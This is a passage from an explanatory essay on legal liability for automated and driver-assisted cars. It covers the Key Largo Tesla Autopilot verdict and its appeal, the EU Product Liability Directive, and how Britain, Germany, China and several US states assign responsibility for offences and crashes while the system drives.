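| Negligence | The company was less careful than a reasonable manufacturer, and this caused the injury | Managers knew from tests that the software missed motorcycles and released it anyway |
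| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous, and this caused the injury | The system switches on where it cannot reliably detect motorcycles |
| Inadequate warning | The company did not properly warn of a danger that was not obvious, and this caused the injury | The manual is vague about what the car fails to detect |
| Misleading marketing | The company made a false claim that it should have known was false, and the injured person relied on it | An advertisement said that the car sees everything around it |

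Unlike a negligence claim, a design claim is about the car rather than the company's behaviour. Florida applies strict liability to defective products, so the motorcyclist would not have to show that anyone was careless. This avoids much of the difficulty Matthias described, because a car may be defective even if its engineers could not have predicted its network's behaviour. But a Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product, so someone injured by a flaw that nobody could have found at the time may still go uncompensated.

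Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The risk-utility test resembles Simpson and Müller's "tolerance level" in weighing the danger against what it would take to reduce it.

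These rules do not excuse a manufacturer when misuse is foreseeable, and a driver looking away from the road is about the most foreseeable misuse of a Level 2 system.

Jurisdictions also differ on how much a victim can collect from each defendant when fault is shared. In some, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim is not fully compensated if the driver has no money. In others, the victim can collect the full amount from either defendant, which must then recover the excess over its own share from the other. If the victim was also careless, courts usually reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault.

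### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

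The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before the trial. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which at his speed gave him 11 seconds. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He therefore had a much better chance to stop than the driver in the invented case, who had a second and a half.

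The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or warn McGee about them. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on an unlit two-lane road where people often walked. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switched itself off because he was not paying attention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had one strikeout earlier on the trip that ended in the crash.

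### Whether the driver had overridden the system

Autopilot would not go faster than 45 mph on that road by itself. McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, and Tesla mainly argued that this overrode the system. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that no car in existence would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake.

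However, McGee's override was only partial. He never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way, and his car continued to steer, whereas in the Katy crash the accelerator was fully pressed. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, about 46 metres from the Tahoe. It gave only a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see while searching the floor. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking, and Judge Beth Bloom left that question to the jury.

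Tesla's argument is fairly good against the complaint that the car failed to brake. It is weaker against the complaint that the car encouraged McGee to stop watching, because automatic steering makes it easier to look away from the road whether the driver or the car controls the speed.

### Three alleged defects

The victims' lawyers argued that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention poorly, and did not make the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

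The braking claim was the weakest. Tesla's expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year towards a dark Tahoe at night, and Tesla concluded that no car of the time could have avoided the crash. The expert had switched off the cars' driver assistance, so the comparison is valid only if McGee had really overridden his. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will brake more often for no reason, and the car behind may then hit it. Tesla owners have complained about such phantom braking.

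The claim about unsuitable roads was stronger, because a working alternative existed. According to the victims' lawyers, General Motors already prevented drivers from using Super Cruise outside the roads it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017. Tesla replied that SAE International's guidance leaves it to the driver to decide where to use a Level 2 system. But SAE International describes what the driver and the system each do at each level, and does not certify that a system designed to fit that description is safe.

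The monitoring claim was also strong. A lockout that a driver can cancel by briefly stopping the car does little to change his habits, and Tesla had a record of McGee's 23 strikeouts. One of the victims' experts, Alan Moore, thought Tesla should have disabled automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts.

It is harder to show that these defects caused the crash. Moore conceded that drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign, and that McGee could have been distracted by his phone in any car. Missy Cummings, another expert for the victims, believed that McGee had relied on the car to "pick up his slack", but accepted that she could only speculate about whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. Judge Bloom nevertheless allowed the claim to go to trial. The victims had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash, and a crash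 can have more than one. The ruling seems right, although a jury could reasonably have decided causation either way.

### What McGee knew and what Tesla had claimed

McGee had never read the owner's manual. Under Florida law, that would normally defeat a claim about the manual's warnings, because a better warning would not have reached him. The victims' lawyers replied that this was partly because Tesla supplied the manual on the car's screen, where it was hard to find. Judge Bloom thought a jury should decide. She also found that the messages on the car's display, such as the reminder to keep his hands on the wheel, were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death.

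Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn, because everybody knows that drivers must watch the road. Judge Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this danger might not be obvious. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop at signs. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

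In terms of the tracing condition, McGee understood his responsibility but not what the car could do. Tesla had much more information about the car's limits but insisted that the driver was responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see this problem in terms and conditions.

The claim for misleading marketing never reached the jury. The victims cited statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. But Florida law allows a claim for negligent misrepresentation only if the injured people themselves relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, standing beside a parked car. This is an odd result, because bystanders have no chance to judge the advertising and can be hurt by drivers who believe it. The marketing still mattered at the trial as evidence of whether the danger of relying on Autopilot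 was obvious.

Judge Bloom also dismissed a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. Such a defect is a mistake in making a particular car, and nothing suggested that McGee's differed from Tesla's design. The victims' lawyers had suggested that mistakes in developing artificial intelligence might count as manufacturing defects. But a software flaw is usually present in every copy, so courts will generally have to treat it as a design defect.

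### The disputed data

The jury also heard much about how Tesla had handled the car's data. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted crash data its cars normally keep. The victims' lawyers also accused Tesla of preventing the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data. Tesla said its failure to produce the evidence earlier was an unintentional mistake, according to Fortune (2025).

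Tesla also said in its motion that the judge had rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the victims' case was not harmed. Tesla therefore argued that the jury should never have heard evidence about this claim, because it shifted the trial's focus from the car to an alleged cover-up. This is one of Tesla's better grounds for a new trial, but evidence about the data was relevant because the two sides still disagreed about which functions had been active.

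### How $129 million became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, and Angulo's losses at $70 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla owed only its own share:

$59 million + $70 million = $129 million

33 percent of $129 million = $42.57 million

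The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle the case for $60 million.

The 33 percent does not mean that Tesla was a third to blame in the moral sense, because strict liability does not require fault. Punitive damages do require fault, and Florida law demands clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a carmaker, this means a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the usual civil one but lower than the criminal one. Before the trial, Judge Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find such recklessness, because the NTSB had warned Tesla about unsuitable roads and there was evidence that Tesla could have restricted the system but chose not to.

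A Florida appeals court had taken a different view of Autopilot in February 2025, about five months before the verdict. The estate of Jeremy Banner, who died in another Tesla crash in 2019, wanted to add a claim for punitive damages. Judge Kuntz (2025) explained in *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025* that the estate had not shown the required level of negligence. The court considered Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and in line with industry standards. Judge Bloom distinguished the Banner case because it was at an earlier stage and its record lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

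### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

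Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber, together with insurance, technology and legal-reform groups, argues that a manufacturer has no duty to add features that were not standard in the industry or to warn of obvious risks. It says that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and calls such liability an "innovation tax". But the victims' best arguments were about when Autopilot should switch itself off, and a company can improve that without abandoning the feature, though it might still decide that it is safer to sell a car with no driver assistance.

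The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law firm and policy centre, concentrates on the punitive damages, arguing that they are unavailable when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less responsible than someone else. Under the last condition, a company that knowingly sold a dangerous system could escape punishment because the driver was even more careless, which makes little sense on an ordinary view of blame.

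The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation, according to Electrek. The word "net" is important. Three times the victims' full losses would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, but three times Tesla's share is $127.71 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the constitution allows no more than Tesla's compensation over again. The possible results are far apart:

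| Decision on appeal | Compensation (millions) | Punitive damages (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 | $200.00 | $242.57 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 | $127.71 | $170.28 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.57 | $42.57 | $85.14 |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 | $0 | $42.57 |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

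Tesla has also asked for the victims' losses to be valued at no more than $69 million, which would reduce the compensation it owes to about $23 million.

### Other verdicts, settlements and the buyers' lawsuit

Tesla has won when the driver was the one hurt. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. A jury would understandably be less sympathetic to someone who misused the system than to a bystander who never agreed to the risk. A manufacturer's chance of losing may therefore depend on who was hurt as well as on the car's design.

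Tesla settled two more cases in 2026. One concerned Johna Story, 71, who got out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her, in the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Her daughter had sued Tesla and the driver.

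The other case concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, who died in California in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire engine at 70 mph (113 km/h). The lawsuit alleged that Tesla's advertising had led him to think the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Judge Vince Chhabria had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, which reported the settlement in September. His finding allowed the claim to proceed but did not establish that Tesla had deceived anyone.

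The terms of both settlements are confidential. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation and the risk of losing, which is a good reason to accept. But no court then decides whether the car was defective, and the next family has to start over with its own experts and data requests.

Buyers who were never in a crash have also sued over what they paid for. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, broke up a class action that accused Tesla of misleading customers about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together. Without one, a buyer who lost a few thousand dollars has little reason to pay a lawyer, even if the claim is good.

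Together with the decision in Benavides, this makes misleading marketing hard to challenge through private lawsuits. People who heard the marketing may each have lost too little to sue alone, and the people their cars hit may have no legal claim because they never heard it. An injured driver such as Mendoza Martinez is better placed to sue, but has to explain why he stopped watching the road.

### The new European rules

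The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses several of the problems in the Key Largo case. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars sold before then generally remain under the old rules, so it will be years before the directive covers most cars on European roads.

Like Florida law, the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product in its own right, whether it comes with the car or is downloaded later. The motorcyclist might therefore have a claim against the supplier of the detection software as well as the carmaker.

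Software updates can extend a manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale. A company can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Suppose a carmaker learns in 2028 that cars it sold in 2027 fail to detect motorcycles at dusk. If it could send out a fix and does not, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the software seemed safe in 2027.

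The directive also helps victims obtain evidence. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court must presume that the product was defective if

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce,
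- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the injured person shows that it is likely but the case's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The motorcyclist might argue that a car steering into a visible rider is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer could answer that the system was working within its known limits and that the driver was there to correct it. SAE International draws a similar distinction between a design limit and a system failure. The presumption for complex cases may help the motorcyclist more, since he could hardly be expected to explain how a neural network works.

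A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence, which individual countries may exclude, preserves part of Matthias's responsibility gap. It should not protect a company that could have found the problem by testing its car with more motorcycles.

The European rule on shared fault is also better for bystanders than Florida's. A third party's fault, such as the driver's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a European court found the car in the Key Largo case defective, Tesla would owe the victims their whole loss and would have to seek McGee's share from him. But the total would probably be much smaller, because European courts tend to award less for pain and suffering and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

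### Who should pay first

Strict liability for manufacturers can compensate victims in full, but it is slow. The Key Largo crash happened in April 2019, and the appeal was still pending more than seven years later. The victims needed experts on software and human attention, as well as lawyers willing to fight a very rich company. Someone with a broken leg and $30,000 in bills would struggle to bring such a case.

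Alternatively, an insurer can compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 takes this approach when a car officially recognised as able to drive itself causes an accident while doing so. The act would not help the motorcyclist in the invented case, because a Level 2 car does not qualify. German law would help him, since it makes a car's keeper liable, up to a fixed limit, for injuries the car causes even if nobody was careless, and requires the keeper to have insurance. The motorcyclist would not need to prove who or what had been steering.

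Insurance is much better for victims in ordinary cases, but its effect on safety depends on whether insurers pursue manufacturers over defects. Insurers see many crashes and can afford experts, so they may notice that one model keeps hitting motorcycles. If they do not pursue the manufacturer, perhaps because each claim is small or the logs are hard to get, drivers bear the cost through their premiums. This is close to the shared burden that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin recommend, which is a fair way to spread bad luck but a poor way to deal with a flaw that somebody could have fixed.

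An invented example shows why the manufacturer's share matters. Suppose that a correction would cost a carmaker $50 million and prevent ten crashes that each cause $10 million of harm. The correction is worth making, because it prevents $100 million of harm. But if the carmaker expects to pay only 33 percent of that harm, it saves money by leaving the flaw alone:

| Who bears the cost of the crashes | Carmaker's cost if it does nothing | Does the $50 million correction save it money? |
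|---|---|---|
| Carmaker pays 33 percent | $33 million | No |
| Carmaker pays everything | $100 million | Yes |
| Insurers pay and never claim it back | $0 | No |

This is one argument for punitive damages, which can make up for crashes that a company would otherwise not pay for. But they are a crude tool, because a company cannot easily predict whether a jury will award nothing or $200 million. The Chamber's concern about innovation is more convincing as an objection to this uncertainty than to liability itself. A carmaker can include predictable compensation costs in the price of a car, which would give companies whose systems crash less an advantage over their rivals.

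Some companies have volunteered to pay. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses in China when its cars were parking themselves. These promises can spare customers a dispute, and they give the company a direct reason to prevent crashes. They are also some evidence of reliability, because a company is unlikely to offer to pay for a system it expects to fail often.

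But the company chooses the terms, so it can limit a promise to slow parking manoeuvres, exclude drivers who ignored a warning, or withdraw the offer for future cars. The promise may also be enforceable only by the customer, not by a stranger the car hits. Volvo's promise covered autonomous driving, so it would not have protected the driver of a Level 2 car.

The best arrangement for the injured motorcyclist is probably for an insurer to pay his bills promptly and then recover the money from the manufacturer under rules like the new European ones. He would not have to wait for the driver and the carmaker to finish arguing about the logs. The insurer would need access to those logs and enough reason to sue. Otherwise, the carmaker could keep selling cars with the same flaw while others pay for the harm.

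## Laws that name who answers while the system drives

An insurer can pay an injured motorcyclist before anyone has settled who was to blame, but traffic police need to name someone when they write a ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi with nobody in the driver's seat after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They contacted the company and let the car go because their ticket forms had no option for a car driving itself.

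Chinese police and courts first identify the driver, then ask whether that person breached a duty of care, and only then decide on a penalty or on liability for a crash, as Guo explains in *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中“驾驶人”概念的重塑* (2025). When software makes the driving decisions, they cannot get past the first step. Legislators can avoid this problem by naming a responsible party in advance. Guo proposes keeping the term "driver" but allowing a company to be one. The company would have to keep the system working properly, and the human would have to take over when necessary and stay in a fit state to do so.

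Naming a company in advance helps because police and victims know whom to approach, and the company knows before it sells the car that it will answer for the driving. But being named does not make the company blameworthy, so it may have to answer for the car running a red light even if none of its engineers could have prevented it.

### What is in force and what is not

Germany has had rules for Level 3 cars since 2017 and for Level 4 cars since 2021. Britain's Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* in May of that year, but its sections on users did not take effect immediately. The government plans to apply the full scheme in the second half of 2027. In *Automated Vehicles Act*, the law firm Shoosmiths calls the legislation "light on detail" and expects many further regulations.

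China's revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law is still a proposal. Legislators first read it on 25 August 2026 and invited comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft leaves its start date blank. Meanwhile, China is piloting Level 3 and Level 4 cars under national rules from November 2023. A safety officer must sit in the driver's seat, and the carmaker must apply together with a company that will run the cars and meet requirements on crash liability, as Duan, Wang and colleagues explain in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (2023).

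In the United States, state law determines who counts as the driver. California's rule on notices to companies, which addresses cases like the one in San Bruno, took effect in July 2026.

### One journey in five stages

A commuter drives her Level 3 car to the motorway, switches on the automated driving system and reads a book. Twenty minutes later the car approaches roadworks and prompts her to take over, but she has fallen asleep. The car slows down and stops in its lane.

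Until a driver switches the system on, she is responsible for any traffic offence in Britain, Germany and China, just as she would be in an ordinary car. If she hits someone in Britain, the victim normally has to show that she was careless before her insurer pays. In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without being at fault, and the driver is liable too unless she can show that she was not at fault. In China, her compulsory insurance pays first, and fault usually determines who pays the rest.

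Suppose a car in Britain speeds while an authorised system is driving and the person behind the wheel is reading. That person is a "user-in-charge", someone who could take control but has not, and commits no offence that arises from the way the car drives. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, which is responsible for the driving. The entity answers to the regulator, which can impose its own penalties, but does not receive the speeding ticket.

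The user's immunity has limits. She still counts as the driver for other purposes, so she commits an offence if she is drunk or has no licence, and she may be guilty of one if the car uses a toll road and nobody pays. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make the system work outside its authorised places and conditions, though not if a fault makes it switch on outside them.

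In Germany, a person using an automated driving system is still the driver, even while reading a book. The law lets drivers turn their attention away from traffic as long as they stay alert enough to take over. To fine a driver for the car's speeding, the authorities would have to show intent or carelessness, and using the system as intended is normally neither. The manufacturer does not receive the fine either, so it is possible that nobody pays.

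Article 97 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would close that gap by making the manufacturer or importer answer to the police for any traffic violation that occurs while automated driving is active. A company that thinks the violation was unrelated to the system would have to prove it. In *热点回应丨自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么*, law professor Wu Shenkuo told Cui (2026) that this puts pressure on the party with more control over the system and more information about it.

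The pressure on manufacturers may be light, because the draft sets no special fines for their traffic violations and leaves the procedure to later rules. Drivers pay 50 to 200 yuan for a routine violation and up to 500 yuan (about $70) in serious circumstances. One such fine would be trivial for a carmaker, but thousands of tickets for the same mistake would be good evidence of a software problem.

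If the car injures someone at this stage, Britain's 2018 act makes the insurer pay without proof that anyone was careless. In Germany the keeper remains strictly liable, and the limit for deaths and injuries in one crash doubles from €5 million to €10 million if the use of the system caused the harm. The commuter can avoid liability as the driver by showing that she used the system properly. China's draft has no special rule for such crashes.

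In Britain, a takeover request starts a transition period, and the user keeps her immunity until that period ends. German law sets no fixed period. The driver must take over without delay after a request, or without one if it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended.

If a car gives its driver ten seconds' notice to take over but hits a barrier after six, while she is still putting her book away, she is immune in Britain. A German court would have to decide whether six seconds was too long for her to take. If it used the average takeover time as its standard, it would punish the minority of drivers who need much longer. A fixed period is fairer to them and easier to apply, as long as the car can drive safely until the period ends.

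The British rule looks worse when the system fails without alerting the user. If the commuter looks up, sees her car steering towards a motorcyclist and has five seconds to brake, German law probably requires her to act. In Britain she could watch the collision happen without committing a driving offence, because she never received a request to take over. The rule means courts don't have to work out when each user looked up, but it also protects someone who could easily have saved a life.

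A user who does take over may find the car already in danger. Suppose it has drifted too close to a lorry, and she hits the lorry a moment after grabbing the wheel. The British act protects her if the crash resulted from what the car did earlier and she drove as carefully and competently as one could expect "in the circumstances". The circumstances should include how recently she stopped reading, since drivers often need several seconds to stabilise a car after taking control.

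The sleeping commuter loses her immunity under British law when the transition period ends. However, an authorised car must still deal safely with a user who does not respond, and she is immune if its failure to do so results in an offence. For example, she might not be held responsible if the car stopped in the dark without switching on its hazard lights when it should have.

She may have trouble proving any of this. A British defendant who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she claims instead that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the evidence is probably in the car's records, and the immunity does little to protect her if she cannot get them.

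In Germany, a driver who sleeps while the system drives breaches her duty to stay alert. If someone is hurt as a result, she may have to pay damages as the driver, alongside the keeper, and may be prosecuted for negligent injury.

China's draft does not mention takeover requests. Responsibility depends on whether automated driving is "activated". If the system stays on while the car slows down, the manufacturer is responsible for violations. If the system switches off because the sleeping woman has not responded to a takeover request, Article 95 treats the car as an ordinary one again, and she would presumably be its driver.

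This gives manufacturers a reason to make the system switch off early. Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on the provisions, warned of this in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* and said liability during the handover remains unresolved. He also wants clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how to prevent tampering. The burden of proof in Article 97 does not fully solve the problem, because it covers whether a violation was related to the system, not whether the system was on. Legislators could adapt NHTSA's 30-second reporting rule and treat automated driving as active for some time after it switches itself off.

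In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, the legal scholar Pi Yong argues that, without special provisions, a person who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, is not guilty of causing a traffic crash under existing Chinese criminal law. He thinks existing offences rarely fit the manufacturer either. He proposes making manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a car's use and prosecuting those that seriously neglect this duty.

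The car has now stopped and is blocking a motorway lane. In Britain the commuter may be guilty of an offence because she failed to take over in time. If the car had stopped without requesting a takeover, she would be immune unless she voluntarily left it there. Someone who climbs over the barrier to avoid being hit has arguably not left voluntarily, but the act does not define "voluntarily". In Germany she is still the driver and has to make the scene safe. China's draft counts parking and temporary stops as "driving on the road", so the manufacturer would answer for the obstruction if the system was still active.

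| Stage | Britain (enacted) | Germany (in force) | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Offence: driver. Crash: driver's insurer, if she was careless | Offence: driver. Crash: keeper, and driver unless she disproves fault | Offence: driver. Crash: insurer, then usually whoever was at fault |
| System engaged | Offence: user immune, entity answers to regulator. Crash: insurer, without proof of fault | Offence: driver, if careless. Crash: keeper, and driver unless she disproves fault | Offence: manufacturer or importer. Crash: no special rule |
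| Takeover request | No change until the transition period ends | Driver must take over without delay. Crash: as before | No change while the system is active |
| No response | Offence: user, unless the car fails to respond safely. Crash: insurer | Offence: driver. Crash: keeper and driver | Offence: manufacturer while the system is active, then probably driver. Crash: no special rule |
| Stop | As for no response | As for no response | As for no response |

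### Whether China's draft covers crashes

Article 97 of the Chinese draft covers only violations, which are breaches of traffic rules, such as running a red light, and may harm nobody. News reports have described the draft as a much bigger change than it is. For example, Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, presents it as settling who is responsible when a Level 3 car commits a violation or crashes.

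Compensation for crashes comes under Article 91, which does not mention automated driving. After the compulsory insurance has paid, the rest depends on whom the car hit:

- If it hit another motor vehicle, the party at fault pays, and if both were at fault they share the cost.
- If it hit a pedestrian or cyclist who was not at fault, the "motor vehicle party" pays.
- If the pedestrian or cyclist was at fault, the motor vehicle party pays less, and no more than 10 percent if it was not at fault itself.

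If the commuter's car hit a motorcyclist while driving itself, the motorcyclist would have to find someone at fault, because a motorcycle is a motor vehicle. That could be difficult, since the commuter was allowed to be reading. A cyclist would not have to. But in either case, it is unclear from the draft whether the "motor vehicle party" is the commuter, the car's owner or its manufacturer.

The motorcyclist could also rely on Article 93, under which manufacturers and sellers are liable "in accordance with the law" if a defective vehicle causes a crash. This is ordinary product liability, and he would generally have to show that the car was defective.

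Article 97 might still help him indirectly. After a crash, the police issue a document stating its causes and each party's responsibility. If they find that the car ran a red light while driving itself, and the manufacturer has to answer for that violation, a court may well conclude that the manufacturer was at fault, though it would not have to. Zheng Fei told Sixth Tone that the provisions do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

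Legislators could have been more specific, as Shenzhen, in southern China, has been since 2022. Its rules make the person in the driver's seat pay for a crash if the car has a driver, or the owner or manager if it has none. Whoever pays can recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. If these rules were combined with Article 97 and the commuter's car ran a red light and injured someone, the manufacturer would get the ticket but, oddly, the commuter would have to pay for the injury.

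### American approaches

On the same journey in California, the commuter would be the car's "operator", which state law defines as the person in the driver's seat. If that seat is empty, the operator is whoever caused the automated technology to engage. That definition did not help the police in San Bruno, who had no procedure for ticketing an absent operator.

Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. The company must forward the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to investigate the company or restrict its permit. Cruise's loss of its permits suggests that this may be a stronger threat than a fine.

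Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator while the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is in the car. This is clear enough for a taxi company that owns both its cars and its software, but less clear for a private buyer who owns the car and only licenses the software. The rule covers only compliance with traffic law, so, like China's Article 97, it leaves open who pays for a crash.

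Michigan traffic law treats the automated system as the driver when it operates without a human. Software cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, so this label achieves little unless a company is responsible for the system. A separate Michigan law from 2016 requires a carmaker that runs an automated ride service under it to assume liability for every incident in which the system is at fault. Injured people still have to show that the system was at fault, but they do not have to work out whether to sue the passenger, the owner or a software supplier.

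### Passengers and operators of driverless services

A passenger in a driverless taxi has none of the commuter's duties. The British act defines a user-in-charge as someone in a car whose system is designed to have one, so sitting in the front of a driverless taxi does not make a passenger a user-in-charge. A passenger who is asleep, drunk or twelve years old breaks no rule about driving. Passengers can typically choose a destination, ask the car to pull over and call the company for help. They can't take over the driving, and a passenger who grabs the wheel may be responsible for what follows.

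Passengers also remain responsible for what they do as passengers, such as opening a door into a cyclist's path. According to Liu (2026), in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, China's draft requires passengers to look before opening a door and the driver to remind them. In a driverless taxi, passengers get that reminder only if the company has programmed the car to give it.

The gap is more serious after a crash. Under Article 85 of the draft, the driver must stop, put out warning signs, rescue the injured and call the police. The chapter on automated driving requires manufacturers to cooperate with the investigation, but does not specify who performs the driver's duties at the scene. Remote staff can call an ambulance but cannot give first aid.

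| Regime | Who oversees a driverless car | Who answers for a traffic violation | Who pays for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (enacted) | Licensed operator | Authorised entity and operator, to the regulator | Insurer, which can recover from whoever was responsible |
| Germany (in force) | Technical supervisor provided by the keeper | Keeper, supervisor and manufacturer, each for their own duties | Keeper, through insurance |
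| China (draft) | Not specified | Manufacturer or importer | No special rule |
| California (in force) | Company with the permit | Company, which receives a notice | Whoever is liable for negligence or a defect |

### What remote staff may decide

Britain and Germany do not expect remote staff to watch each car as a supervising driver would. Under the British act, a car does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot make an unreliable car legal by having someone in an office ready to brake. The licensed operator must oversee the service, deal with problems and help passengers.

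German law describes the remote role in more detail. A technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from elsewhere. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the information needed to decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must switch the system off when the car signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after a safety stop.

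The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it and refuse any that would endanger people. This prevents a careless click in an office from sending a car into a crowd. When a dangerous manoeuvre does go ahead, investigators therefore have two possible failures to look for, one by the supervisor and one by the car.

Germany's technical supervisor is not a driver and so, unlike a driver, does not have to disprove fault after a crash. The vehicle's keeper must take out insurance that covers the supervisor. Under German trial rules in force since December 2025, however, someone who steers a car remotely is legally a driver. That distinction seems right, because a supervisor who only responds to the car's prompts controls much less of what it does than someone who steers it.

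### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in the street, some for several minutes, and blocked other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

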